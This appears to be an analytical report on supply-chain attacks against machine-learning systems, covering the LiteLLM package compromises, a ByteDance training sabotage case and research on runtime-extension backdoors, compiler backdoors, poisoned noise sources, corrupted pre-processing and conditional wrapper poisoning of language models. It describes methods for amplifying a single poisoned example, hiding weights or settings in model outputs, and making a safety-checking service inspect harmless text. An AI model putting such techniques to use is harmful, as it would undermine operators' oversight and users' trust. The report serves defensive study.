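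On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker had needed to defeat several independent controls, but the later analysis makes them look much less independent. The leaked key gave access to the owner's token, which gave access to the tokens of two engineers. A two-person rule protects against one dishonest or careless person, but here one attacker could act as both people.

The container image's build records still listed the lookalike repository as the source. Anyone who compared that entry with the correct name could have spotted the extra hyphen, although it was easy to miss at a glance.

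Pinning a version again protected users who had done so, but the effect on containers differed from March. In October, images tagged "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" contained the malicious build for over two and a half hours, so an operator who had chosen "main-stable" in the hope of a well-tested version also received the malware. Customers who used the company's private enterprise registry did not.

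The maintainers have since replaced their signing key and, according to an update of November 15, moved to signatures that need no stored key, which leaves one less secret for an attacker to steal. This alone would not prevent a repeat of October, since a hijacked release system could still obtain a valid signature. To deal with the cause, they said they would revoke every token for every internal system and outside service, as The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) reports.

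### Downloads and victims

Reports of both attacks quote large download figures, most of which measure how popular LiteLLM is. ITPro gives 95 million monthly downloads for March, which averages about 88,000 every 40 minutes across all versions. Some of those downloads went to people who had asked for an older version.

The security firm Wiz put downloads of the malicious October version, 1.107.0, from PyPI at about 49,000, The Vanguard USA reports. Help Net Security cites an estimate of 23 million downloads a week for the whole package, or roughly 237,000 in the 104 minutes that 1.107.0 was available. If traffic that day was typical, only about a fifth of the downloads in that period were of the malicious version. The rest were of other versions, presumably because many projects pin a specific version.

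Even 49,000 is a count of downloads, which may be higher or lower than the number of victims. Build systems download the same package repeatedly, and security firms download packages to study them. One download may also end up in a container image that runs on hundreds of servers. The news site The Record wrote that the attack had probably affected tens of thousands of users, but that estimate may simply be based on the download count.

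Stolen data is better evidence. In August 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive taken in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security. CloudSEK, another firm, found a similar number of exposed organizations. A company's domain in the archive suggests that some of its data leaked, but not that anyone then broke into its systems. The firmest evidence for October is that within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. At least some victims therefore lost credentials, but the number is unknown.

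Ruling out exposure is sometimes easier than measuring its extent. When researchers found a malicious version of Mistral's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM could tell its users that they were safe from it because LiteLLM's software contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs the package. An operator can rule out exposure this way only if it has a complete list of its software's components.

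### The ByteDance intern

Both LiteLLM attacks depended on stolen credentials, but in a case at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, the person responsible already worked there. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged the training of the company's AI models. ByteDance confirmed part of the story on October 19, saying an intern in its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training for one of the team's research projects. It said it had dismissed the intern in August and that the interference had not affected its commercial products or large language models.

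Some posts claimed that the sabotage had disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost ByteDance tens of millions of dollars, figures the company called seriously exaggerated. Others claimed that the intern had used a flaw in how shared model files load to run code in colleagues' training jobs, but ByteDance did not confirm that method.

In November, Chinese media reported on an internal company notice saying that the intern, unhappy with how the team allocated its resources, had written and altered code in June and July to attack the training jobs. ByteDance also sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars), which is the company's claim rather than a court's assessment of the damage.

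If the intern altered code that colleagues relied on, this was a substitution that affected training, not serving. The public statements do not specify which code. The interference went on for weeks, according to the dates in the notice. Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, and a team whose jobs keep crashing will probably look for a bug long before it suspects a colleague.

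## What a component can reach once it is loaded

Our classifier uses Pillow only to resize photographs, but a contaminated copy could also rewrite the model's scores, change the threshold or read other users' photographs. It would need no extra permission, because Python loads every package into the memory of the program that imports it and puts no barrier between packages.

### Shared memory in Python

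A running program is a process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so a web browser can't normally read what a password manager holds in memory. All code within a process shares that process's memory. Our classifier runs as one Python process, which contains the web server, Pillow, PyTorch, the model and the operator's own code.

One package can overwrite another's functions because Python finds functions by name. When the classifier calls softmax, Python runs whichever function that name currently points to. Python also loads each package once and shares that copy with every part of the program that imports it, so a change that one package makes to PyTorch affects the whole program.

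The working values inside a function are slightly harder to reach. They exist only while the function runs, and other functions can normally access only what it passes to them. But Python has debugging tools that let a function inspect the code that called it. When the classifier calls Pillow, Pillow can use these tools to read or change values that the classifier never gave it. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) explain in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* that importing a package gives it access to the program's shared functions and settings, and calling one of the package's functions gives it access to these working values as well.

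Because a contaminated package shares memory with the classifier, it could also defeat a check that compares the classifier's loaded functions with trusted fingerprints, by overwriting the fingerprints or the function that compares them. A separate process could do the checking from outside, though Gao and colleagues think this would be too complicated in practice.

### What an ordinary dependency can do

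Gao and colleagues consider an attacker who knows which framework a service uses and can contribute code to one of its dependencies. Because the operator already watches for suspicious requests to the operating system and unexpected network traffic, the attacker avoids both and uses the dependency to weaken the model or its defenses.

| What the dependency changes | Effect |
|---|---|
| The function that runs the model | A few pixels with secret values produce a label the attacker chose |
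| The tokenizer | The model receives an instruction that the user did not write |
| The resizing method | Image-scaling attacks work again |
| The model's output | The replies carry hidden pieces of the weights |
| The request to a safety-checking service | The service checks a harmless text in place of the real prompt |
| The softmax function | Attempts to copy the model look like ordinary use |

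The resizing example shows why reading the operator's own code may not help. Area scaling protects a classifier against image-scaling attacks, so a careful operator selects it by name. The contaminated dependency makes that name refer to a method that skips pixels. The operator's code still specifies area scaling, so it looks safe.

The softmax attack targets a defense against model copying. People who copy a model through its public interface often send inputs on the border between two categories, because those answers reveal the most. A defense can flag inputs whose two highest probabilities are close, say 51 and 49 percent. An altered softmax could report 90 and 10 percent for the same input without changing the label. In our classifier, the same change would push doubtful photographs over the 80 percent threshold, so some users would get a label instead of "not sure".

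Sending out a model's weights by hiding them in its replies is slow. An image generator could hide data in the lowest bit of each color value, which gives 3 × 256 × 256 bits, or 24 kilobytes, for a 256 × 256 pixel picture. At that rate, a 4-gigabyte model would take more than 160,000 pictures.

Gao and colleagues illustrate these attacks with short code sketches and descriptions. They give no success rates and do not test whether real monitoring tools would miss the changes. One sketch compares five pixel positions with four values, so its trigger could never match as printed. The underlying mechanism is not in doubt, but their conclusion that a few Python tricks can get past all existing safeguards rests on argument rather than experiment.

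### How many packages have this access

Every package in the process has the same access, including packages the operator has never heard of. Gao and colleagues counted 14 direct and transitive dependencies for requests, a popular Python library for fetching web pages, and 305 for transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models and similar networks. Among Python packages from 50 popular Linux projects, none had more than 150.

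These counts are for development, which usually involves extra packages for testing and documentation. A serving container can leave many of those out, so 305 is probably too high for a production system. But the count doesn't include code that arrives with a model. Transformers has a setting that lets it download and run such code, and Gao and colleagues report that developers often leave the setting on permanently.

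One study examined whether maintainers of machine-learning software discuss supply-chain security. The researchers collected 549,635 issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed changes) from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub. They used GPT-3.5 to pick out those that might concern a known safeguard and GPT-4 to classify them. When two researchers checked a sample of 200 pull requests by hand, they found that the method had caught 97.8 percent of the relevant ones and that 78.9 percent of those it flagged were relevant.

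Security made up 1.4 percent of the discussions at PyTorch, 1.8 percent at TensorFlow and 0.9 percent at Keras. The share was larger in some projects that build on such frameworks, including 4.5 percent at Streamlit and 4.1 percent at Gradio, both tools for making web interfaces. Pinning versions was the most widespread topic, with at least ten discussions in 21 of the 50 projects, though developers mostly wanted reproducible results. Isolating code, which would address shared memory directly, had at least ten discussions in only six projects. The Linux projects showed a similar overall pattern.

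The share of a project's discussions that concern security is a crude measure of awareness, because a big framework receives so many ordinary bug reports that security will always be a small share. The highest score, 14 percent, went to a beginners' course from Microsoft. Size doesn't explain all the variation, though. PyTorch Lightning and Keras have similar numbers of discussions, but security accounts for 4.3 percent at one and 0.9 percent at the other.

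Maintainers' responses to security proposals may be more informative. Most projects accepted between 75 and 90 percent of them, while PyTorch accepted 64 percent. PyTorch's maintainers rejected two proposals to remove optional dependencies, even though the contributor explained that this would reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks. In one case, a maintainer saw little value in the change because the package was small and many users needed it anyway.

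### Extensions inside the runtime

The runtime has more privileged access than an ordinary package. It must support processors from many manufacturers, so it accepts extensions that rearrange a model's calculations or run them on particular hardware. For speed, these extensions work directly on the tensors in memory instead of on copies.

In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension to find out what this access allows. The extension, AiSpy, opens no network connections and starts no other programs. It monitors the numbers that pass through the runtime and changes some of them when it detects a particular situation.

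How much a loaded extension can access depends on the runtime and on whether that runtime is training or serving a model. During training, the software computes a correction for each weight, called a gradient, and then applies it. An extension that acts between those steps can change what the model learns.

| Runtime | What an extension can observe and alter |
|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime, when training | Weights and gradients, just before the runtime applies the corrections, as well as training examples and their labels |
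| PyTorch | Much the same values, but only at documented points where outside code can attach itself |
| TensorRT, NVIDIA's runtime for serving | Only the inputs to the one operation that the extension performs |

These limits apply only to the official interfaces. A contaminated Python package in a PyTorch service could also use the shared memory described above. The differences still matter for our classifier, because a TensorRT extension that performed the last step of the calculation could change the scores but would not receive the other layers' weights through the interface.

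### Making one poisoned picture count

Rahaman and colleagues say that conventional data poisoning usually requires contaminating 5 to 10 percent of the training set, whereas someone who uploads pictures to public sources typically controls less than 0.1 percent. Their first main attack uses the extension to close this gap.

An outside collaborator submits a picture with the wrong label and two additions. One is the trigger that will later activate the backdoor. The other is a faint noise pattern across the whole picture, which the extension knows in advance. The extension compares each training picture with this pattern and adds up the small agreements over all the pixels, so it can recognize the picture even after routine cropping or color changes. It then removes the noise, feeds the picture back into later batches and enlarges the corrections that result. The model learns the trigger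 as though it had seen many poisoned pictures:

*p*_eff = *p*₀ × *k* × *s*

Here *p*₀ is the real share of poisoned pictures, *k* is the number of repeats and *s* is the enlargement. With 200 repeats and an enlargement of five, a share of 0.02 percent, or one picture in 5,000, has the effect of 20 percent. The standard CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 pictures, so a single picture there would need about 2,000 repeats to have the same effect. The extension can adjust the number of repeats after counting the pictures.

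Rahaman and colleagues tested two existing backdoor methods on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. BadNets uses a visible white square as its trigger, and WaNet slightly warps the picture. They trained the model with a single poisoned picture. The table shows the share of pictures with the trigger that the model then assigned to the attacker's category, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | BadNets alone | BadNets with AiSpy | WaNet alone | WaNet with AiSpy |
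|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

In their introduction, the researchers claim a success rate of over 97 percent on all three datasets, but their measurements range from 92 to 98 percent. The effect is very large either way.

A single picture also escapes tools that look for groups of unusual training examples. Two such tools found 96 and 98 percent of the BadNets pictures in CIFAR-10 when these made up 2.5 percent of the data, but missed the picture when there was only one. Tools that can recognize a BadNets backdoor by examining the trained model should still work, because the extension does not hide the finished backdoor.

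### Recovering the training settings

The second main attack steals the settings that a company used to train its model. The researchers estimate that finding good settings by trial and error can take up to 20 days of GPU time for the language model LLaMA-2-7B.

The training settings take up very little space. AiSpy recorded five: the learning rate (how large each correction is), which had 37 options; the optimizer (the method for applying corrections), which had three; and three others with four options each. A setting with *n* options needs log₂ *n* bits, rounded up, so the total is 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14 bits, less than two characters of ordinary text.

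AiSpy either hid these bits in the model's weights or taught the model to answer certain questions with code words. The collaborator examined the published weights or sent the finished model nine questions. Both methods recovered every setting in all 19 combinations of language model and dataset. Further training on clean data weakened the code-word responses but left the bits in the weights intact.

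To show that the settings were worth stealing, Rahaman and colleagues compared them with randomly chosen settings. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On one dataset, LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity was 24.6 before this training, 11 after training with the best settings, and 385 after training with the random ones. The random settings had made the model much worse, and a competent engineer would have discarded the result. A thief who can already make sensible guesses would probably gain much less than these figures suggest.

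### The outside collaborator and other limits

Both main attacks need a collaborator outside the runtime. In the backdoor attack, the collaborator must get an image into the training data and later send the trigger to the trained model. In the settings attack, the collaborator must be able to read the weights or query the model. One person can play both parts, and the collaborator and the extension need to share a secret only once, when the attacker builds the extension. The attacker must still get the malicious extension installed and have a way to reach the data or the model.

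Other versions of AiSpy work without a collaborator. One adds noise to the corrections late in training to make the model slightly worse. In nine tests, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points, or 1.4 on average, which an engineer could easily blame on bad luck or poor settings. Another version identifies 25 important weights during training and reverses their signs when the model goes into use. This cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger image network, from 89 percent to 0.5 percent on ImageNet. A drop that large would be hard to miss, so this version is better suited to sabotage than to quiet manipulation.

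In another version, which matters more for serving, the extension looks for a trigger in each input and changes the scores after the model has run. Rahaman and colleagues call the result a "clean model, dirty system", because inspecting the weights would reveal nothing wrong.

The researchers ran their main experiments as ordinary Python scripts, then repeated some of them inside ONNX Runtime Training 1.19.2. The repetition shows that the attack can run inside real runtime software. The results were nearly identical, but this was not an independent confirmation, because both versions of the backdoor tests started from the same trained model and used the same data and random seed.

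None of the five malware scanners identified AiSpy as malicious. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the scanners' public rules do not cover this kind of extension, so the test reveals a gap in the rules rather than a failure to detect something they cover.

The paper cites the attack on LiteLLM as evidence that a substituted component could reach its victims. Its text dates the attack to 2024, but its reference list gives the correct year, 2026; the attack happened in March. The attack is evidence only for the delivery route, because the compromised LiteLLM packages stole credentials and are not known to have altered any model's calculations.

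### A compromised source of random numbers

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. The prompt guides the process, but the noise also shapes the picture. If the later steps add no randomness of their own, the finished picture *x*₀ depends only on the starting noise *z* and the prompt *c*, for a given model and settings:

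*x*₀ = *f*(*z*, *c*)

In *DiffusionHijack* (2026), You, Zheng and colleagues replaced the function that supplies a diffusion model's noise with one that always returns the same numbers, without changing the model's weights. An attacker who guesses the user's prompt can try different noise beforehand, choose a picture and make the user's system produce exactly that picture.

The researchers tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, with 100 trials for each condition. They compared pictures using structural similarity, a score that reaches 1 when two pictures are identical. Repeated runs with the same prompt scored 1.00 under attack. Without the attack, they scored about 0.18 on the two older models and 0.40 on the newest. A second version of the attack, which controlled the random numbers at every step, also scored 1.00 on one of the models when the later steps used randomness too.

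A perfect score mainly shows that an attacker who controls the noise can make the generator repeat a picture, which generators of this kind normally do anyway when the user fixes the random seed. Control was much weaker when the attacker had not anticipated the prompt. At the normal setting for how closely the picture follows the prompt, the similarity was 0.22, compared with 0.11 for fresh random noise and about 0.18 for two ordinary pictures from the same prompt. The claim in the paper's abstract that the attack works "independently of the user's prompt" therefore holds only in a weak sense.

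The researchers also describe the attack as inherently undetectable, but they tested only one detector, a safety checker that looks for inappropriate images. Between 98 and 100 percent of the attack pictures got past it. A user might notice the attack more often, because someone who asks for two pictures of a cat on a windowsill and gets the same picture twice has good reason to suspect a fault.

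Their remedy, a hardware device that produces random numbers from quantum processes, brought similarity back to normal levels. But in the experiment, the researchers passed the new noise directly to the image generator, bypassing the contaminated function, so any independent source of unpredictable numbers would probably have worked as well. They list the operating system's own generator as a cheap alternative. Other malicious code in the same Python process could still replace the noise from either source after it arrived.

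Language models also use random numbers to choose the next token. You et al. suggest that a similar attack could influence those choices, but they did not test it. Our photo classifier makes no random choices after training, so this attack would not affect it.

### A compromised compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular processor. In 1984 Ken Thompson showed that a malicious compiler can put a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to the compilers that prepare trained models for use.

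Researchers altered TVM, a widely used model compiler, so that it added a hidden test to a model during compilation. The compiled model gives the attacker's answer if the input contains a certain pattern of repetition, and its normal answer otherwise. The training data and the original weights contain no trace of the backdoor, because the compiler adds it after training.

Clifford and colleagues describe three ways for such a backdoor to reach a victim. The attacker can publish a model that is already compiled, distribute a contaminated compiler, or contribute a new part to a genuine compiler, for example to support a new kind of processor. The success of the third method depends on how carefully the compiler's maintainers review contributed code.

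The compiler's backdoor worked every time on images and text, with no loss of accuracy on normal inputs. Backdoors in weights often do less well because the network has to learn them from examples and can get them wrong. The compiler's backdoor instead tests inputs with an exact rule.

Testers are unlikely to find the pattern by accident. The image version uses a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colors, which requires 300 yes-or-no choices and so allows 2³⁰⁰ patterns. The text version depends on seven intervals of up to nine words each, which allows 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns. A search of Wikipedia found no match. A determined tester who knew the general form could perhaps try every text pattern, but not every image pattern.

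However, Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that JPEG compression or random noise could disable the image pattern. Our classifier receives JPEG files and then shrinks them, which would probably destroy the pattern unless the attacker had designed it to survive both compression and resizing.

Inspecting the compiled model is possible but difficult. When the researchers converted one language model's machine code back into a readable form, they found that the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. They expect that someone who knew exactly what to look for could find it, but that someone doing a general search would not. A signature on the compiled model would not help, because it would only confirm who supplied the file.

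As Rahaman and colleagues note, Simin Chen and colleagues showed in 2026 that small rounding differences from compilation can by themselves turn a model that behaves normally into one with an active backdoor.

### From the laboratory to production

The shared-memory attacks apply most directly to production services, because these use Python, as laboratory ones do. How much a contaminated package can reach depends on how the operator has divided the service. If our classifier ran Pillow in one process and the model in another, a contaminated Pillow could still alter the photographs, but Python would no longer give it access to the scores or the threshold.

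It is harder to know how well the runtime attacks would work. AiSpy has its widest access in ONNX Runtime's training software, so a company that trains in PyTorch and uses ONNX Runtime only to serve models would not expose its gradients in the same way. The researchers used public datasets and fairly small models on machines they controlled. Operators of a production system may also change its runtime version or hardware, which could break an attack that relies on particular internal details.

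All these experiments started with the malicious component already in place, so they measured what it could do but not how often an attacker would manage to install it. The two attacks on LiteLLM show that installation is possible on a large scale, at least for packages.

None of the four papers reports a real attack that secretly changed a model's calculations in one of these ways. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that real supply-chain attacks on machine-learning frameworks had so far used the conventional method of compromising the underlying computer. The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM targeted credentials. The ByteDance case comes closer to an attack on a model's calculations, but the company has not confirmed how the intern interfered with training.

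Attackers have a practical reason to prefer credentials, because they can use or sell them immediately. A hidden backdoor is valuable only to someone who knows which service runs the altered model and wants to fool it. But the known cases may also be unrepresentative. A component that changed only a few numbers would not freeze a computer the way the March version of LiteLLM did, so the record of conventional attacks is weak evidence that subtler ones have not happened.

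## Corrupted pre-processing

A contaminated Pillow can spoil our classifier's answers without interfering with other packages, by preparing the photographs badly. The model then runs as its developers intended, with its weights intact, but on the wrong numbers.

### Black arrives as gray

A model's weights are suited only to inputs prepared the same way as its training data. For our classifier, that means pixel values between −1 and 1. Suppose someone replaces the scaling step with one that produces values between 0 and 1.

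| Pixel | Original value | What the model expects | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Dark gray | 64 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mid-gray | 128 | about 0 | about 0.50 |
| White | 255 | 1 | 1 |

On the scale the model learned, 0 means mid-gray, so black now looks like mid-gray and mid-gray looks like light gray. If the correct value is *x*, the model receives (*x* + 1)/2, which halves the contrast and makes everything except white brighter.

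The trouble starts in the first layer. Each unit there multiplies the pixel values *x*ᵢ by its weights *w*ᵢ, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. With the wrong scale, the sum becomes

Σ*w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ + 1)/2 + *b* = ½Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + ½Σ*w*ᵢ + *b*

The part that depends on the picture shrinks by half, and a fixed amount unrelated to the picture is added. For example, a unit that responds only to values below −0.5 normally responds to pixels with original values from 0 to 63. On the wrong scale no value is below 0, so this unit never responds, even to solid black. Other units respond too weakly or too often, and the errors carry over into later layers. But edges and shapes stay where they were, so the model still gets many pictures right.

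The program reports no error, because the input is still a block of fractions with the right shape. Even a stricter check that every value lies between −1 and 1 would pass, since values from 0 to 1 fall within that range.

### What wrong preparation costs

Qiu and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes by running several widely used image classifiers on two Android phones with pictures from ImageNet, a standard test collection. For the baseline, they prepared each picture as in training, and in each of the other tests they introduced exactly one error. The table gives the loss in top-1 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the model gives the correct category its highest score.

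| Error | Example | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing method | Bilinear resizing in place of area averaging | 1–3% |
| Channel order | Blue, green, red in place of red, green, blue | 7–19% |
| Scale | 0 to 1 in place of −1 to 1 | Up to 20% |
| Rotation | Picture turned by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

Rotation did the most damage, even though most of the models had been trained on randomly altered pictures, including rotated or flipped ones. The damage from a wrong channel order varied with how much a model relied on exact pixel values rather than shapes.

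These figures are for image classification and do not hold for every task. For models that locate objects in a picture, a wrong channel order or scale lowered the standard score by at most 4 percent, and a different resizing method changed it by 0.1 percent. Wrong scaling seriously harmed models that recognize spoken commands, but similar bugs had less effect on models that judge the sentiment of a text.

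All these errors were accidental. The researchers collected them from engineers who ship such products, then reproduced them in controlled tests. The results therefore show how much damage a corrupted step can do, but not how often anyone corrupts one on purpose. Qiu and colleagues report that engineers needed weeks or even months to find some of these bugs, because they had to record the output of each suspect step and compare it with that of a correct pipeline. Deliberate sabotage could easily take as long to find, since most engineers would first look for an honest mistake.

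### Altered Android apps

Sang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the Model*, made changes of this kind deliberately. They collected 1,046 apps from Google Play and found 517 that used TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for phones. Of these, 320 used MLKit, Google's ready-made toolkit for tasks such as finding faces. The researchers took the MLKit apps apart, altered the code that passes each picture to the model, and rebuilt the apps. The changes, which required no knowledge of the model, made the code supply a false height, width or rotation.

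They report successfully inserting their code into 261 of the 320 apps, or 81.56 percent. This figure does not measure how many apps then gave wrong answers, or how often.

There is much less evidence on accuracy. The paper shows two apps, one that detects faces and one that separates a person from the background, that stopped working when the rotation was wrong. It also reports that most of the altered apps picked at random for testing did not work normally, but gives no error rate. Delay was measured on a test phone using MLKit's own sample code for face detection, which avoided differences between apps. Larger heights and widths made detection slower. Some apps could not be installed after the change, and it is unclear whether the 261 include any of these.

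The rotation result is believable because Qiu and colleagues also found rotation to be the most damaging error. But the 81.56 percent is easy to misread. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on models that run on phones and similar devices, describes the 261 apps as compromised. It lists the figure alongside success rates for attacks that made models give wrong answers, which measure something different. Of the 17 attack papers in the review, only the one that reported this figure targeted pre-processing. The review excluded work that dealt only with servers, so we can't tell from it how much research exists on serving pipelines like our classifier's.

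Repackaging an app also differs from compromising a server. The attacker starts with a copy that anyone can download and needs no access to the developer's machines. The difficulty is getting people to install the altered version. Sang and colleagues assume that the attacker offers it in third-party stores, which seldom check whether an app is genuine. People who use the official store still get the original, and Android will not install the altered copy as an update to it, because the attacker lacks the developer's signing key.

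An attacker targeting a server first needs a way into the operator's software, such as a stolen publishing credential. A single change then affects every user without any of them installing anything. The Android study shows that many apps are easy to modify once someone has a copy, but it is not evidence that servers are equally easy to compromise.

### Removing a protective step

Some pre-processing steps mainly serve to clean up hostile input. Removing one barely affects ordinary inputs but lets hostile ones through uncleaned. For example, changing the resizing method can let image-scaling attacks through.

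In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) give figures for a similar case involving text. They built a detector that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Someone can disguise machine-written text with homoglyphs, which are characters from other alphabets that look like ordinary letters, or with zero-width spaces, which are invisible. A human reader sees no difference, but the tokenizer breaks the altered words into fragments. In one sample with homoglyphs, it produced about four times as many tokens as for the unaltered text.

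The detector's protective step is text normalization, which replaces look-alike characters with ordinary letters and deletes invisible characters before the text reaches the tokenizer. It follows fixed rules and has no learned parameters, so an operator can switch it on or off without changing the model.

The researchers submitted their results to RAID, a public benchmark with a hidden test set of 672,000 texts. They trained one model on normalized text and another on raw text, then tested each with and without normalization. The table shows the share of machine-written texts each model detected when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of human-written texts.

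| Training text | Normalization in use | No disguise | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Yes | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Normalized | No | 95.3% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Raw | Yes | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Raw | No | 97.2% | 85.8% | 73.8% |

For the model trained on normalized text, removing the step almost wiped out detection of both disguises, while the result for undisguised text barely moved. The weights were the same in both tests. The benchmark includes nine other alterations, such as paraphrasing and misspelling, and none of those results changed by more than 0.3 points. (The paper's abstract compares the 11 and 1 percent with 97 percent, but the 97 percent comes from the model trained on raw text.)

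The model trained on raw text held up much better because it had seen disguised examples in training. Normalizing the training data turned many of those examples into exact copies of the undisguised versions, and the researchers removed the duplicates. An operator who normalizes text in both training and serving is therefore the most exposed if someone later removes normalization from serving.

Mady and colleagues note that repeated training runs of one configuration differed by up to 10.7 points, so small gaps between the two models mean little. A fall of more than 80 points with identical weights is far larger than this variation. The same two disguises also weakened Fast-DetectGPT, an unrelated detector with a different tokenizer. Its ranking score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.60 on text with zero-width spaces, and normalization raised it to 0.88.

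The researchers were looking for the best defense against people who disguise text, not studying sabotage. But a substituted component that returned text without normalizing it would put the detector in the same position, and ordinary testing might not reveal the change. On three other test sets without disguised text, the model trained on normalized text averaged 93.35 percent accuracy with normalization and 93.55 percent without it. An operator who looked only at those results could reasonably conclude that normalization was useless.

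### A hidden condition in the wrapper

A language model often comes with a wrapper (code that builds the prompt and formats the reply) and metadata (a settings file that the wrapper reads). An operator may verify the weights but check these two files much less closely. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attacker who takes a genuine model, leaves its weights alone, and uploads it to a public site with an altered wrapper and metadata. Other developers then download the bundle and mistake it for an official release.

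The wrapper changes the model's reply only if two conditions hold:

*A* = *C*₁ ∧ *C*₂

*C*₁ is true if a marker hidden in the wrapper matches a fingerprint in the metadata that only someone with a secret key can compute. *C*₂ is true if the wrapper's text matches a second stored fingerprint, so the attack stops working if someone edits the code. If either condition fails, the reply passes through unchanged. A scan of only one of the two files can miss the attack because the condition is split between them.

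The change happens after the model produces its reply, so this is strictly post-processing. However, the same wrapper also prepares the prompt, and a similar condition could trigger a change to it.

Arif and colleagues tested 15 models in 75 combinations of model and test case. The condition gave the right result every time, as expected, because it is a simple comparison of fingerprints that does not depend on the model. They also measured how often the altered text was still visible or active in the final output, before and after applying four defenses. These were a metadata scan, a wrapper scan, a check for suspicious content (PromptShield), and a digital signature that covered the model but not the wrapper or metadata.

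| Model | Before defenses | After a defense (lowest to highest of the four) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98% | 68–75% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 69–76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 72–79% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 71–78% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94% | 76–82% |

Partial signing appeared to lower the attack's success rate by 12 to 23 points, which is hard to explain because a signature check that ignores the altered files should have no effect. Some of the reduction under the other defenses may therefore also come from how the researchers displayed or processed the output. Arif and colleagues argue that signing the whole bundle would block the attack because the altered files would fail the check. This holds only if the attacker cannot obtain a valid signature.

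For ethical reasons, the researchers used only harmless changes. Adding a banner, changing a disclaimer and emphasizing some of the text worked every time. Reordering recommendations worked in 17 percent of cases and reordering sources in 0.5 percent, mostly because few replies contained a suitable list.

The banner barely affected scores on ordinary accuracy tests, though a person reading the replies would have noticed it immediately. Across six standard tasks, including news classification and arithmetic problems, accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +1.7 percentage points, because the scoring software picked out the answer and ignored the text around it. The banner had a larger effect on image captions, whose similarity to the original captions fell from 1.00 to 0.89 and returned to 1.00 when the researchers removed the added text.

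The weak point of the attack is the secret key. Neither published file contains it, so someone has to supply it on the machine that runs the wrapper, for instance through an environment variable. An attacker who can only publish files on a public site would need an accomplice or some other access to the victim's system to do this, although the scenario assumes that the attacker cannot run arbitrary code there.

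### Constant, selective and triggered corruption

Constant corruption, such as a wrong scale or a false rotation, affects every input. Selective corruption affects only inputs with a particular property, such as texts that contain homoglyphs. Triggered corruption stays inactive until a signal chosen by the attacker appears. In DeepPayload, a 2021 attack that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe, researchers inserted a hidden trigger into finished models in Android apps. The attack worked on 54 of 116 apps, and the altered models behaved normally until the trigger appeared.

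Overall accuracy falls by *q* × *d*, where *q* is the share of inputs affected and *d* is the loss of accuracy on those inputs. The table applies this to a version of our classifier that handles 10,000 photographs a day and normally labels 70 percent of them correctly. The losses for scale, resizing and rotation come from the ranges that Qiu and colleagues measured, which we interpret as percentage points.

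| Corruption | Inputs affected | Loss on those inputs | Extra errors per day | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: wrong scale | 100% | 20 points | 2,000 | 50% |
| Constant: worse resizing method | 100% | 2 points | 200 | 68% |
| Selective: dark photographs turned on their side | 2% | 30 points | 60 | 69.4% |
| Triggered: one photograph with a secret mark | 0.01% | Always wrong | At most 1 | About 70% |

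If the operator has people check 1,000 random photographs each day, the measured accuracy will typically vary by about 1.4 points by chance, since √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014. A fall to 50 percent would be obvious on the first day. A fall to 68 percent could be mistaken for chance variation on any one day, but a week of such results would reveal it. To distinguish 69.4 from 70 percent with reasonable confidence, the operator would need about 23,000 checked photographs, which would take more than three weeks. The change to the single marked photograph would not be detectable in the measured accuracy.

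The operator could find the selective attack much faster by measuring dark photographs separately. There are about 200 a day, and a 30-point loss would stand out even in a group that small. But this works only if the operator thinks to measure the right group.

Among these examples, the subtle constant change causes more errors than either the selective or the triggered one, and the operator could easily overlook it for a few days. An attacker who only wants to make a service worse therefore has little need for a trigger. Triggers are useful when one particular answer matters, as in an identity check, where letting the wrong person through could do more harm than mislabeling 2,000 dogs.

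The chance of a complaint also depends on whom the corruption affects. Constant corruption gives many users bad answers, although most will probably blame a bug. If a text detector stops normalizing its input, the people whose disguised texts now get through benefit and have no reason to report the failure.

The attack by Arif and colleagues is unusual because its trigger does not depend on what a user sends. Once the key is present, the wrapper alters every reply it can, so the corruption would seem constant to users. An engineer who tested the same files with known inputs on a machine without the key would find nothing wrong.

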